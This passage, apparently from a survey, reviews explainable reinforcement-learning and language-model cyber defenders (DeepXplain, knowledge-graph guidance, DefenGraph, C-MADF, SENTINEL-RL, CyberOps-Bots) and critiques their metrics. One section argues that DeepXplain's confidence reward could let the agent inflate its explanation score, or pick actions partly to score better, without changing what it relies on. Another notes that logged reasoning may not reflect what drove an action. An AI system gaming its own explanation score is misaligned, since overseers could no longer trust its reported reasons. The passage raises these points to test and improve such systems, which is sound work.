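4. Another network with a memory combines $g_t$, $p_t$ and the defender's last action with the previous *belief state* to produce a new one, $b_t$. From this, a policy trained with PPO picks one of 29 actions.

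A person could inspect the candidate states in Le and Stadler's defender, but DeepStage's belief state is a list of learned numbers without fixed meanings.

The actions carry costs, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.20 for killing a process and 0.80 for cutting off a host. The reward is

$$R = \alpha_k R_{\text{security}} - 0.1\,\beta_k\, C(a)$$

where $C(a)$ is the cost and $R_{\text{security}}$ is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the attack advances. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ depend on the stage. Training uses the true stages, recorded by the software that ran the attacks.

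The testbed, which Phan and colleagues call a proof of concept, had six Ubuntu machines and one attacking machine. MITRE's Caldera, a tool for imitating attackers, ran randomised variants of ten scripted attacks.

### DeepXplain's three explanations

Suppose DeepXplain isolates the file server from the earlier example, where an attacker used a stolen password and started an unsigned program. DeepXplain produces a structural, a temporal and a policy explanation.

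The structural explanation is the part of the provenance graph that best preserves the predicted stage $\hat{k}_t$:

$$G_t^{*} = \arg\max_{G' \subseteq G_t} P(\hat{k}_t \mid G')$$

Phan and Bauschert run GNNExplainer for 100 steps on each graph, then keep nodes in order of importance until those kept account for at least 90% of the total importance. In the example, these nodes might be the login, the program and its connection to the payroll database, and the attack stage would be lateral movement.

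The temporal explanation measures how strongly the stage's probability would respond to a small change in each past graph's numbers:

$$I_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial P(\hat{k}_t)}{\partial g_i} \right\rVert_1$$

A high value for the graph from ten minutes ago might point to the stolen login.

The policy explanation does the same for the chosen action and each number in the belief state:

$$A_i = \left| \frac{\partial \pi(a_t \mid b_t)}{\partial b_t^{(i)}} \right|$$

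Phan and Bauschert write that this could reveal, for instance, that a high stage probability led to the action. But the belief state mixes the stage probabilities with everything else, and nothing in the system translates its numbers back into events. So an operator would learn only that, say, the 17th number mattered a lot. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so the operator couldn't tell whether raising that number would make isolation more or less likely.

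### Training the policy on its explanations

Unlike post-hoc methods, DeepXplain uses its explanations during training, so that the policy comes to depend on the evidence the explanations cite.

To compare the two, Phan and Bauschert convert the structural explanation into a list as long as the belief state. They add up the learned numbers $h_v$ of the graph's nodes, weighted by importance $w(v)$, and combine the result with the stage probabilities:

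$$g_t^{*} = \sum_{v} w(v)\,h_v, \qquad \phi_{\text{XAI}} = \frac{W_g\, g_t^{*} + W_p\, p_t}{\lVert W_g\, g_t^{*} + W_p\, p_t \rVert_1}$$

The list $\phi_{\text{policy}}$ contains the values $A_i$, scaled to add up to 1. The *alignment loss* is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \lVert \phi_{\text{policy}} - \phi_{\text{XAI}} \rVert_2^2$$

A second term scores the explanation's *confidence*:

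$$\text{Conf} = 0.4\,C_{\text{graph}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{temp}} + 0.4\,C_{\text{policy}}$$

$C_{\text{graph}}$ is the share of total node importance that the explanation keeps. $C_{\text{temp}}$ is high when the temporal explanation concentrates on a few moments. $C_{\text{policy}}$ is the cosine similarity of $\phi_{\text{policy}}$ and $\phi_{\text{XAI}}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Training then maximises

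$$J = J_{\text{RL}} - 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.05\,\text{Conf}$$

where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary expected reward.

### Results on the testbed

Phan and Bauschert averaged their results over ten runs. They compared DeepXplain with DeepStage, with DeepStage plus post-hoc explanations, and with an earlier risk-based defender. They also trained versions of DeepXplain without each of the two new terms.

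| Defender | Average F1 | Success rate | Confidence | Fidelity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based defender | 0.728 | 68.5% | – | – | – |
| DeepStage, explained post hoc | 0.887 | 84.7% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| DeepXplain without alignment loss | 0.900 | – | 0.79 | – | – |
| DeepXplain without confidence reward | 0.910 | – | 0.74 | – | – |
| DeepXplain | 0.915 | 89.6% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

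Success means the attacker never reached a critical stage such as command and control or exfiltration. Failures fell by about a third, from 15.3% to 10.4% of attacks. That would be a worthwhile gain even if nobody looked at the explanations. *Fidelity* measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the evidence an explanation cites is removed. *Compactness* is the share of the graph that the explanation needs, so lower is better.

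The tables give no measure of spread between runs, so it is hard to judge whether a gain of 0.028 in F1 could be due to chance. All 16 figures for the two older defenders exactly match those in the DeepStage paper, so Phan and Bauschert probably reused them instead of running those defenders again.

### A score the agent trains to raise

Phan and Bauschert take the higher confidence to mean that the evidence is more consistent and reliable. But DeepXplain trains the agent partly to maximise confidence. A high score shows that the training achieved this objective, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are true. Without the confidence reward, the score is 0.74, just 0.03 above the post-hoc baseline, so most of the improvement depends on rewarding the agent for the score.

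Each part of the score can also be high when an explanation is wrong. The explanation keeps nodes until they hold 90% of the importance, so $C_{\text{graph}}$ can hardly fall below 0.9. This adds 0.36 to the confidence score, regardless of what the policy does.

$C_{\text{temp}}$ is higher when an explanation concentrates importance on fewer past graphs. It is 0 if four graphs matter equally, and 0.88 if one has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each. An attack that unfolds over an hour should get a spread-out explanation, which lowers the score. A concentrated explanation can even be a warning sign. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) describes graph neural networks that learn simple but misleading patterns and then give overconfident explanations that point to the wrong features. One of its strategies is to query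 the graphs with the most concentrated explanations.

$C_{\text{policy}}$ measures agreement between two lists that describe different things. The first gives the sensitivity of the action to each number in the belief state, and the second is a projection of the graph's contents. Phan and Bauschert don't explain how they set the matrices $W_g$ and $W_p$ that make the lists comparable. If training adjusts these matrices too, they could end up turning almost any subgraph into something resembling $\phi_{\text{policy}}$.

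The reward could also distort what the defender does. During reconnaissance, $\beta_k$ is 0.5, so the penalty for killing a process is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.01, while the penalty for ordinary monitoring is 0.0005. If the terms are on the same scale, an increase of about 0.2 in confidence would offset the difference. The defender might then kill a process partly because that action gets a better explanation score. The results don't suggest that this happened, but they don't rule it out.

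Training a policy to be explainable is legitimate if it changes what the policy relies on. Fidelity is the better evidence that DeepXplain does this, because it isn't part of the training objective. It rose from 0.62 to 0.79 while the explanations became smaller, as one would expect if the policy had come to depend on the evidence in them.

Fidelity has weaknesses too. Removing nodes leaves a graph unlike any in training, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) repeats the criticism that this makes such scores hard to trust. The two scores in the table also come from different models, so the difference between them may only reflect DeepXplain's greater sensitivity to missing data of any kind. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examined several similar graph networks designed to explain themselves in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the networks and the measures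 of faithfulness.

### The subgraph explains the stage

Even a perfect subgraph would explain only part of the defender's decision. It preserves the predicted stage, so it can show why DeepXplain predicted lateral movement, meaning that the attacker was moving between machines. Isolating the file server and killing the program both suit that stage, so the subgraph can't show why the defender chose isolation, which carried four times the penalty.

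The policy doesn't have to follow the stage estimate either. It also receives the graph's 128 numbers and its memory of earlier steps, so it may be responding to something unrelated to the stage. The gradients trace the action back only as far as the unnamed numbers of the belief state. The alignment loss encourages the two explanations to agree during training but doesn't guarantee that they will for any one decision. *DeepFaith*, from the same group, covers incident reports written by language models, but a report based on these two explanations still wouldn't establish why the defender acted.

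One remedy would be to run GNNExplainer on the policy itself and look for the smallest subgraph that preserves the probability of isolating the file server. The search would also have to cover earlier graphs, because the belief state depends on them.

### A test outside the training objective

The scripted attacks make a more independent test possible. A tester could take a step at which DeepXplain isolates the file server and cites the stolen login, then replay the attack with the attacker getting in another way. The logging software would build a new provenance graph from that run, so the policy would receive a graph of events that actually happened rather than the original graph with the login removed. The tester would record the probability of isolation, not the probability of the attack stage, and would run the replay many times because no two runs match exactly.

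The test also needs a comparison that keeps the login and removes an equal amount of uncited activity. Suppose the probability of isolation is 0.80 in the original attack. If it falls to 0.30 without the login but only to 0.76 without the other activity, the explanation cites evidence that affected the decision. If it falls to 0.30 in both cases, the policy is reacting to any change. Further replays could keep the login and vary everything else to test whether the login is enough by itself to trigger isolation.

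To check the confidence score separately, researchers could continue training the finished DeepStage policy on the two explanation terms alone, with a penalty for any change in its choice of actions. If confidence rises from 0.71 towards 0.86 while the replays give the same results as before, the policy has learned to score better without changing what it relies on.

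## What does a knowledge graph add to a learned defender?

A knowledge graph can hold general knowledge that the provenance graphs Phan and Bauschert use don't contain, such as which weakness a program exploits or what stopped a similar attack last year. Researchers have used knowledge graphs to train defenders and to advise the people who respond to attacks.

### Four kinds of graph

Papers on cyber defence use the word "graph" for at least four things. The table shows part of each for the earlier incident with the stolen password and the unsigned program.

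| Graph | A small part of it for this incident | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Workstation – file server – payroll database | Where could the attacker go next? |
| Provenance | Login with the stolen password → unsigned program → connection to payroll | How did this connection come about? |
| Knowledge | File server *accepts* password logins; multi-factor authentication *counters* stolen passwords | What is known to work against this kind of attack? |
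| Causal | Unsigned program → traffic to payroll ← nightly backup | Would killing the program stop the traffic? |

A topology graph, like the one Sandoval and colleagues give their agent, includes routes that nobody has used yet, while a provenance graph includes only events that took place.

Provenance and causal graphs are easy to confuse because both have arrows from earlier things to later ones. A provenance arrow records one event, such as a program opening a connection at 10:42. A causal arrow links two variables across many incidents and means that changing the first would change the second. In the example, the nightly backup also sends traffic to payroll, so killing the program might not stop all of that traffic.

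One database can combine several of these. Many knowledge graphs include the network's layout and its recent alerts.

### Early attempts to guide training

In Piplai, Ranade and colleagues' *Using Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning for Malware Analysis*, an agent had to find the malicious process on an infected machine. The team used the malware's file hash to find articles about it or similar malware, and extracted facts from them into a graph. With a reward based only on disk and network activity, the malicious process ranked 9th of 99. It fell to 11th when the team used the graph to steer the agent's exploration. It ranked first only when the reward included two facts from the articles: the malware's processes run at high priority and start many threads. The method therefore depends on existing descriptions of the malware or similar malware.

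A later paper, Piplai, Anoruo and colleagues' *Knowledge Guided Two-player Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Attacks and Defenses*, trained a defender and an attacker together on a simulated network of 15 machines. Its graph links known weaknesses to countermeasures. Software looks up the countermeasure for a weakness and matches its wording to one of the defender's actions, $b^*$. When the defender explores, it tries action $b$ with probability

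$$P(b) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b-b^*}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

where the actions are numbered. At first $\sigma$ is small, so the defender mostly tries the recommended action. It grows during training to let in the others. The software keeps shuffling the other actions' numbers, since otherwise an action would get extra trials just for being next to $b^*$ in the list.

With a defender, the attacker's total reward reached 1,707.7 after 700 steps, compared with 3,608.4 without one. That comparison measures the benefit of having a defender at all. A defender that acted at random limited the attacker's reward about as well, but it took much more of the network offline. In the direct test of the graph, over 12 episodes, the guided agents finished sooner in some episodes and later in others. Piplai (2023), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that prior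 knowledge improved efficiency by about 4% and measures such as network availability by about 50%.

In the two-player system, the graph affects only exploration during training. The trained policy doesn't use it to choose actions, so deleting it would not change the defender's behaviour. The graph may still help a developer understand how the policy came to favour patching.

### A graph built from the agent's own experience

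Towhid, Iqbal and colleagues, in *Cyber Threat Mitigation with Knowledge-Infused Reinforcement Learning and LLM-Guided Policies*, keep the graph in use after training. Their agent responds to single network flows, each a group of packets between the same two addresses and ports. The loop has six steps:

1. A decision tree classifies the flow as benign or as one of seven types of attack. Each path through the tree is a *signature*, and there are 1,451 of them.
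2. Software calculates how reliable that signature has been. If it has matched $N$ flows and classified $C$ of them correctly, its confidence is $B = (1+C)/(2+N)$. With 95 correct out of 98, that is 0.96.
3. The software looks up the detected type and the signature in the knowledge graph. The graph links each type of traffic to the actions tried against it and their rewards, and to the types that the detector has confused it with.
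4. A small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini, receives these facts as text. It returns one action and the reward that action earned in the past.
5. The policy receives the suggestion and its past reward along with the detected type, the signature and its record. It picks one of 14 countermeasures or takes no action.
6. The agent gets a reward. Training then updates both the policy and the graph from the stored results.

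Training also penalises the policy for departing from the language model's choices:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{LLM}}\big)$$

The second term grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the language model's. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 sped up learning but slightly lowered the final reward, so Towhid and colleagues start with a high $\lambda$ and steadily reduce it.

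The flows come from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of recorded traffic. Each episode is one flow and one action, so the agent never faces an attack that unfolds over time. The rewards also come from language models. Three OpenAI models chose and ranked five countermeasures for each type of attack. The top one earns 5 points, the fifth earns 1, and anything outside the list loses 5. For benign traffic, any countermeasure loses 5.

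The baseline was PPO without the graph or the language model. The last column below shows results for a policy that was first trained for ten passes to copy the language model's choices.

| Traffic | Test flows | PPO | With graph | With graph and copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 681,396 | −5.0 | −0.11 | 4.99 |
| Port scans and denial of service | 161,563 | 5.0 | 4.98 to 5.0 | 4.99 to 5.0 |
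| Password guessing over SSH | 1,769 | 1.99 | −3.87 | 1.97 |
| Password guessing over FTP | 2,380 | 1.99 | −4.99 | 1.98 |
| Attacks on web applications | 654 | −5.0 | −4.88 | −4.94 |
| Infiltration | 601 | 5.0 | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Reported average | | 1.13 | 2.88 | 4.91 |

The reported averages don't follow from the rows above them. Weighting each class by its number of test flows gives about −3.05, 0.84 and 4.97, which would make the improvement larger than reported.

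Nearly all of that improvement is on benign traffic, where plain PPO took a needless action every time. Avoiding those actions would matter a great deal on a real network. But the detector recognises 99.9% of benign flows, and the policy receives its output, so the rule "do nothing if the detector reports benign traffic" would have been almost perfect. Given the detector's published accuracy, a fixed table matching each detected type to its top-ranked countermeasure would average at least 4.98. The graph and the language model made up for PPO's failure to learn a simple rule, but the experiment doesn't show that the task needed either of them.

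When the detector was wrong, plain PPO chose correctly more often than the graph-guided agents, even though the graph was supposed to help most in those cases. Towhid and colleagues attribute this to PPO's tendency to filter traffic, which is the best response to four of the attack types. They also note that nothing indicates the detector's mistake to the language model unless the graph already contains that particular confusion. Consulting the language model raises the time per decision from 1.7 milliseconds to 0.88 seconds.

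This graph explains little about the agent's decisions. An operator who asks why the agent filtered some traffic could learn that filtering had earned 5 points against port scans. It earned them because three language models had ranked it first, and the answer includes nothing about the operator's own network. Phi-3.5 adds little reasoning of its own in such cases, because its prompt includes the instruction "You must select the action with reward 5.00".

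### Advice for human defenders

A knowledge graph can also support people directly. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an assistant that watches alerts during training exercises and recommends responses based on earlier exercises. *DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes DefenGraph, a later system for assisting human defenders, built by several of the same researchers. DefenGraph has no policy trained by reinforcement learning to explain.

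The data came from a simulated seaport with more than 55 computer and industrial systems. In a five-day exercise, six professional attackers faced eight defenders. The exercise produced over 6.1 million alerts but only 326 incident tickets, the defenders' own notes on what they had found and done. After expert review, the team had 55 confirmed sets of an attack, its alerts and the matching ticket. (The evaluation uses 56, with 32 to build the graph and 24 for testing.)

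Ordinary text search did badly on this material. For a login alert on a Linux server, it retrieved a ticket about a Windows login, which led to flawed advice. DefenGraph instead searches a graph with two layers. The *static* layer holds the network's design, typical attacks and past responses. The *dynamic* layer starts with the network's design and adds timestamped alerts, logs and tickets as they arrive.

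When an alert comes in, DefenGraph looks for similar alerts on the same machine, then for similar cases on other machines. If it finds neither, it falls back on the machine's place in the network. It scores a path through the graph by multiplying how well each link matches the alert, so two links that match at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A language model then filters out irrelevant paths. It also scores the paths from the dynamic layer, and DefenGraph multiplies each score by

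$$w = e^{-\alpha\,|t_i - t_q|}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the recorded event, $t_q$ is the time of the alert, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly old events lose weight. Finally, the language model writes recommended actions with the commands to carry them out, and lists the parts of the graph behind each one.

Wang and colleagues compared the recommendations with what the human defenders had written in their tickets. The results with GPT-4o were:

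| Knowledge available | Ticket actions recovered | Recommendations matching a ticket | Harmful or mistaken recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 10 of 172 | 5 |
| Text search | 20.3% | 14 of 171 | 6 |
| Static layer | 52.2% | 36 of 147 | 8 |
| Both layers | 72.5% | 50 of 171 | 6 |

The full system also recovered the most ticket actions with three other language models, at rates from 46.4% to 59.4%. Of its 171 recommendations, 121 matched no ticket. This makes its precision look poor, but some of the extra steps may have been sensible, because tickets usually record only the outcome of an investigation.

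The graph made the advice more relevant without making it safer. GPT-4o gave about as many harmful or mistaken recommendations with both layers as with no knowledge at all. Of DeepSeek R1's 111 recommendations, 11 were faulty. In one case, a language model recommended blocking remote access because of a harmless failed connection. Wang and colleagues expect human defenders to catch such errors easily, but they didn't test this.

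### A causal map of permitted steps

Zhang and colleagues' Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF) blocks disruptive actions until the required investigation is complete. An algorithm learns the system's causal model from past logs. It first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent once certain others are known. For example, unusual logins and traffic to payroll may rise together. If logins give no further information about the traffic once the algorithm accounts for an unsigned program, it removes the direct link between them and keeps the links that connect each to the program. It then infers the directions of cause and effect from the remaining links, sometimes with rules from experts, such as that a process must start before it can send traffic.

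The system next builds a map of an investigation. People define the stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. Software permits a step between stages only if the order makes sense and the causal model's prerequisites for the next stage are met. Steps with weaker statistical support stay on the map, but they trigger closer monitoring and possibly human review.

The two policies that choose among the permitted actions have the same network design and different rewards. The *Blue* policy earns most for stopping an attack after collecting the required evidence. The *Red* policy earns most for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify. One measure of their disagreement is

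$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_B(a \mid s) - \pi_R(a \mid s)\big|$$

Suppose Blue assigns a probability of 0.7 to isolating the file server and 0.3 to further inspection, while Red assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. Then $D$ is 0.5. If $D$ is above a set threshold, the case goes to a human.

Zhang and colleagues' Explainability-Transparency Score is a weighted sum of clarity, completeness and confidence. Clarity rises when the explanation concentrates on a few features, but completeness rises when it draws on a variety of them, so the two partly cancel out. They report that the score is higher when the policies agree, but this is weak support for the score because agreement between the policies is one of the terms in its formula.

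The 1.8% false-positive rate reported earlier depended heavily on the causal model. Without it, the rate was 59.4%. With the causal model but only one policy, the rate was 21.2% for Blue and 25.1% for Red. It is odd that Red alone raised more false alarms than Blue alone, because Red's purpose is to prevent them. Zhang and colleagues write that removing Blue shows its role in keeping the system sensitive to attacks, but the share of attacks found rose slightly when Blue was removed, from 96.1% to 97.2%.

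These tests also measured only detection, which is narrower than defence. The system labelled recorded traffic as attack or benign and was compared with intrusion detectors, so the results can't show whether the knowledge graph prevents bad decisions to isolate machines.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of taking a step that the true causal structure forbids is at most $\rho$ at each point, the expected number of such steps over $T$ steps is at most $\rho T$. With $\rho = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, the limit is one forbidden step. But nobody knows the true causal structure of a working network, so nobody can calculate $\rho$ directly.

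Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, avoid this uncertainty by using a formal causal model of the CAGE 2 game, though a real network has no such ready-made model. The causal structure greatly reduces the number of strategies to consider, and their method searches the remaining ones again at each step. The method matches the best results on the benchmark with about a hundredth of the computing time of its closest competitor.

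### When the graph is the reason

A fact in a graph can be the reason for a defender's action only if it affected the choice. C-MADF meets this condition for one kind of question, which is why the defender didn't take an action that the map ruled out. Suppose an operator asks why the defender kept inspecting the file server instead of isolating it. If the map didn't permit isolation at that stage, the probability of isolation was exactly zero, and the map fully explains why the defender didn't do it, even if the causal model behind the map is wrong about the network.

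After the evidence has been gathered, the map may still allow three actions, which are isolation, killing the program and further inspection. It can't explain why the policies preferred isolation to the other two, because that preference comes from ordinary neural networks. The map fully explains a choice only when it allows just one action.

In Towhid and colleagues' system, the graph's suggestion is part of the policy's input, so it may well be a reason for the policy's action. A developer could check by replacing the suggestion with a different action and keeping the rest of the input the same. If the policy still filters the traffic, the suggestion wasn't needed for that decision.

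DefenGraph's sources seem to influence its own advice. In one case, using only the static layer, it recommended blocking a single address. With the dynamic layer, it also found a recent ticket about other addresses in the same range and recommended blocking the whole range, as the human defenders had done. If a company connected DefenGraph to a trained defender that had just isolated the file server, DefenGraph might find a ticket from last year in which isolation stopped a similar attack. The ticket could help the operator decide whether to approve the action, but the defender's policy would not have received it when choosing that action.

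### Keeping the graph current

An out-of-date graph can supply a convincing reason that is no longer true. For example, it might link the file server to a weakness that an administrator fixed last week. When Wang and colleagues removed DefenGraph's dynamic layer, its recommendations tended towards outdated tickets.

Much of the updating depends on people. When Wang and colleagues emptied the dynamic layer of past tickets before each exercise, GPT-4o recovered 37.4% of the ticket actions, about half as many as with the tickets in place. It recovered 52.2% with the static layer alone, and the other three models showed the same pattern. A nearly empty dynamic layer may therefore be worse than none, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. A full dynamic layer keeps growing and would need pruning in practice. Each run with GPT-4o already takes 26 to 44 seconds.

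Updating a signature's confidence in Towhid and colleagues' graph requires knowing whether the detector classified each flow correctly. CICIDS2017 includes the correct labels, but on a working network an analyst would have to check at least a sample of flows.

For C-MADF, Zhang and colleagues suggest relearning the causal model weekly for stable industrial systems, and daily or after significant changes for office networks. They would test each new model alongside the old one before letting it restrict the defender. They also warn that an attacker who tampers with the logs could distort what the system learns. People still define the stages of the investigation, so a new kind of attack may need one they haven't defined. A new map can also change what the policies must learn, so their procedure retrains or fine-tunes both policies after each update.

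Frequent updates also make auditing harder. If the map changes every day, the organisation has to keep every version, because an auditor who wants to know why the defender couldn't isolate a server last month needs the map as it was then.

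## How do language models put a defender's decisions into words?

An operator responding to an attack may not have time to read a subgraph, a list of gradients or a map of permitted steps. A language model can turn any of these into a paragraph within seconds. How much the paragraph explains depends on what the language model does in the system.

The earlier explanation was that the defender isolated the file server because a stolen password had opened a path to payroll. If a language model chose to isolate the server, this is its account of its own choice, but if a trained policy chose, it is the language model's guess about the policy's reasons. A language model can also plan the defence and leave the details to trained agents. It may then be able to explain why a defender went to that part of the network, but not why the defender picked that server. Other systems use a language model only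 during training and delete it afterwards, so it can't explain anything during an attack.

### Writing up a policy's decision

*DeepFaith* and SENTINEL-RL both use a language model to describe decisions that another part of the system has made. Vallabhaneni and colleagues had two reasons for not letting SENTINEL-RL's language model make the decisions itself. First, a mid-sized company may have 10,000 to 100,000 machines and more than a million recurring connections a day, which is too much data to fit in a prompt, and the model's output would be partly guesswork if it saw only some of the data. Second, free text comes with no guarantee that a recommended action makes sense for the network. They also expect the language model to produce false statements at times, so they rely on other parts of the system for security.

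A case goes through seven steps:

1. Software watches the network's logins and raises an alert when one machine starts more than 25 of them within ten seconds (2.31 seconds).
2. A database extracts the *two-hop subgraph*, which is everything within two links of that machine (0.08 seconds).
3. A graph attention network condenses the subgraph into 64 numbers (0.05 seconds).
4. A policy trained with PPO picks one of five actions. It can query the security software on the machines, the directory of user accounts, a database of known threats or the firewall, or it can stop and give a verdict (0.04 seconds).
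5. A second language model, the critic, checks that the system has cited enough evidence for the proposed action (0.07 seconds).
6. The narrator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, writes an account of the case (3.78 seconds).
7. A human analyst approves or refuses.

The times are medians over 100 runs and add up to 6.33 seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe this as a full cycle that ends with human approval, but they list no time for a human step, so the measurement must end when the recommendation appears on screen. The total also seems to leave out most of the investigation, because the policy needs evidence from two sources before it can give a verdict, and none of the timings covers the queries that would collect it.

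If the steps run in the order of the timings, the critic finishes before the narrator starts, so it can check the evidence for the action but not the finished narrative. The paper nevertheless describes the narratives as "gated by a critic". For easily reversed actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, the system acts once the critic approves, without waiting for the analyst.

In the file-server example, the narrative would probably mention the unsigned program, because the server's security software would report it. But the policy's verdict may have had nothing to do with that program. In training, the policy's only input was the 64 numbers, which summarise a graph of machines, users, services and network segments, with the logins and connections between them. The graph has no nodes for programs, so unless the software adds the query results to it, only the narrator receives that evidence.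 The narrator can't work out the policy's reasons from the 64 numbers either, since none of them has a fixed meaning.

The policy also doesn't choose the containment action (isolating the server or killing the program), because four of its five actions gather information and the fifth gives a verdict. Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't explain which component makes that choice.

The narrative can still be useful even if it doesn't describe what led the policy to its decision. An analyst who reads that one account logged in to 30 machines in ten seconds can check this in the logs and decide what to do.

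On the Los Alamos data, the precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.87 reported earlier give an F1 score of 0.89. Vallabhaneni and colleagues claim the best precision and the best F1 among comparable detectors, but they list a higher F1, 0.92, for a detector called LMDetect. They copied the other detectors' scores from the original papers, whose tests may have used different days of the data.

The training results are odd too. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, yet its average return per episode is 8.74, close to a stated maximum of 9. Perhaps each episode contains nine cases, but the paper doesn't mention this.

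The evaluation measures data-loading speed, the delay before an alert, the policy's accuracy and total response time, but not whether the narratives are correct or whether analysts understand them.

### A chatbot for the operator

Unlike a narrator, which gives one account of each case, a chatbot can take questions. In *Design of an Autonomous Cyber Defence Agent using Hybrid AI models*, Loevenich, Adler and Lopes (2024) combine a trained defender with a chatbot that serves as the interface for human experts. They tested the defender, which protects a segment of a network with the same kinds of action as in CAGE 2, against two attack strategies in a simulator.

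The chatbot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a store of information, here cybersecurity knowledge graphs, for entries relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* that Loevenich's language model was meant to make the defender's decisions more transparent to the user and had no effect on training.

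A chatbot using a knowledge graph can give an operator a well-sourced answer about what an exploit does or how to protect a server against it. It is less suited to explaining why the defender restored Enterprise1. It might answer that restoring a server evicts an attacker with root access, which is a good general reason, but the defender may have been reacting to a false alarm. To explain the decision properly, the chatbot would need information about the policy, such as its input at that step and how its choice changes when the input does.

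Loevenich and colleagues compared the chatbot with a baseline on measures of retrieval and text generation. These measures suit a reference tool, but a chatbot could score well on them without any information about the policy.

Automatic scores for text can be misleading. Tholl and colleagues tried BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, on recommendations from language models. When the right answer was to restore a compromised operational server, a model that ignored the server and recommended allowing traffic on an Enterprise host scored 0.87. On another question, a reasonable alternative to the expected answer scored only 0.76. The researchers ended up marking the answers by hand.

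### A planner above trained agents

*Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberOps-Bots, a system in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, makes part of the decision. The system defends simulated cloud networks of 30 to 450 machines in Yawning Titan. Qwen3-8B directs four types of agent that the researchers trained separately. Fortify agents patch weaknesses, Purge agents reset and patch infected machines, Block agents isolate machines, and Recover agents return isolated machines to service.

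At every step, the planner receives a text description of each subnet, including how many machines the attacker holds, how vulnerable the subnet is and how often attacks have hit it recently. The description also includes the *critical distance*, the smallest number of links between a compromised machine and a high-value one. In Network F, the critical distance is 2 while the attacker holds only the laptop, and it falls to 1 when the attacker takes the file server, which connects to the payroll database. Software calculates this distance in advance because language models are unreliable at working it out from a grid of connections.

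The planner then follows ReAct, a prompting method in which a language model writes out its reasoning before each action and reads the result before the next one. The planner can order an action on a particular machine or assign one of the trained agents to a subnet. The system logs the planner's reasoning.

If the planner isolated the file server directly, the log covers the whole decision. If it assigned a Block agent to the subnet, the log covers only why that subnet needed one. The agent then picks the machine using a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which produces no text, so the operator still has no explanation of why it isolated the file server instead of the mail server.

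The planner's log has an advantage over SENTINEL-RL's narratives because the planner writes its reasoning before it acts. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before it, so the reasoning can influence the action. SENTINEL-RL's narrator starts writing only after the policy has finished. But the planner's reasoning doesn't always determine its action, which may depend on something in the prompt that the reasoning leaves out.

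Peng and colleagues counted as hallucinations both statements that contradict the description of the network and output in a format that the software can't use. Across 1,000 decision steps, hallucinations appeared in 8.90% of the reasoning and 0.71% of the final answers. They attribute the difference to ReAct's repeated checking, because without ReAct both rates were 8.52%.

An operator reading the log would therefore find an error in about one step out of 11. If the two rates count steps in the same way, at least 92% of the steps with faulty reasoning still ended in an answer without an error. The model may have corrected itself before answering, or the answer may not have depended on the faulty statement. The rates don't show which happened, and the log is a good guide to the decision only in the first case.

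The hallucination rates also don't measure how good the planner's decisions are. When the researchers removed the planner's long-term memory of attacks, its hallucination rates stayed almost the same, at 8.91% and 0.71%, so its log would have looked about as accurate as before. But the average share of machines that were neither compromised nor isolated fell from 89.72% to 69.08%.

The log needs to include the planner's full prompt as well as its reasoning. According to the paper's text, when an attacker gets close to a high-value machine, the software looks up similar past attacks and adds the most likely next moves to the prompt. The paper's pseudocode does the opposite and returns nothing when the attacker is close. An auditor could tell which version ran only if the log kept the prompt.

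One experiment by Peng and colleagues connects the planner's words to its actions. They instructed it, in ordinary language, to prioritize the availability of the server subnet, and the share of healthy machines there rose from 84.83% to 91.07%. In the logged example, the planner strengthened the servers before any immediate threat appeared, then accepted more risk in other subnets, and finally isolated machines on the attacker's predicted path.

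The researchers changed one input and measured the effect, which is a better kind of evidence than a plausible log entry. The change made the defence slightly weaker, and it held out for 95.88 steps on average instead of 98.91. However, the researchers tried only one instruction and didn't test whether analysts could follow the log.

The planner is also fairly quick, taking 0.34 to 0.37 seconds per decision, though systems made up only of trained agents took 0.07 to 0.14 seconds. The researchers kept it quick partly by strictly limiting how much the model writes, so faster decisions may come with shorter explanations.

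### A language model as the defender

Castro and colleagues replaced the trained policy with language models in CAGE 4. Software turns each observation into text that gives the mission phase, the result of the defender's last action, messages from the other defenders and a list of suspicious events. The language model replies with an action and a reason for it. If the software can't interpret the reply, the defender does nothing on that step.

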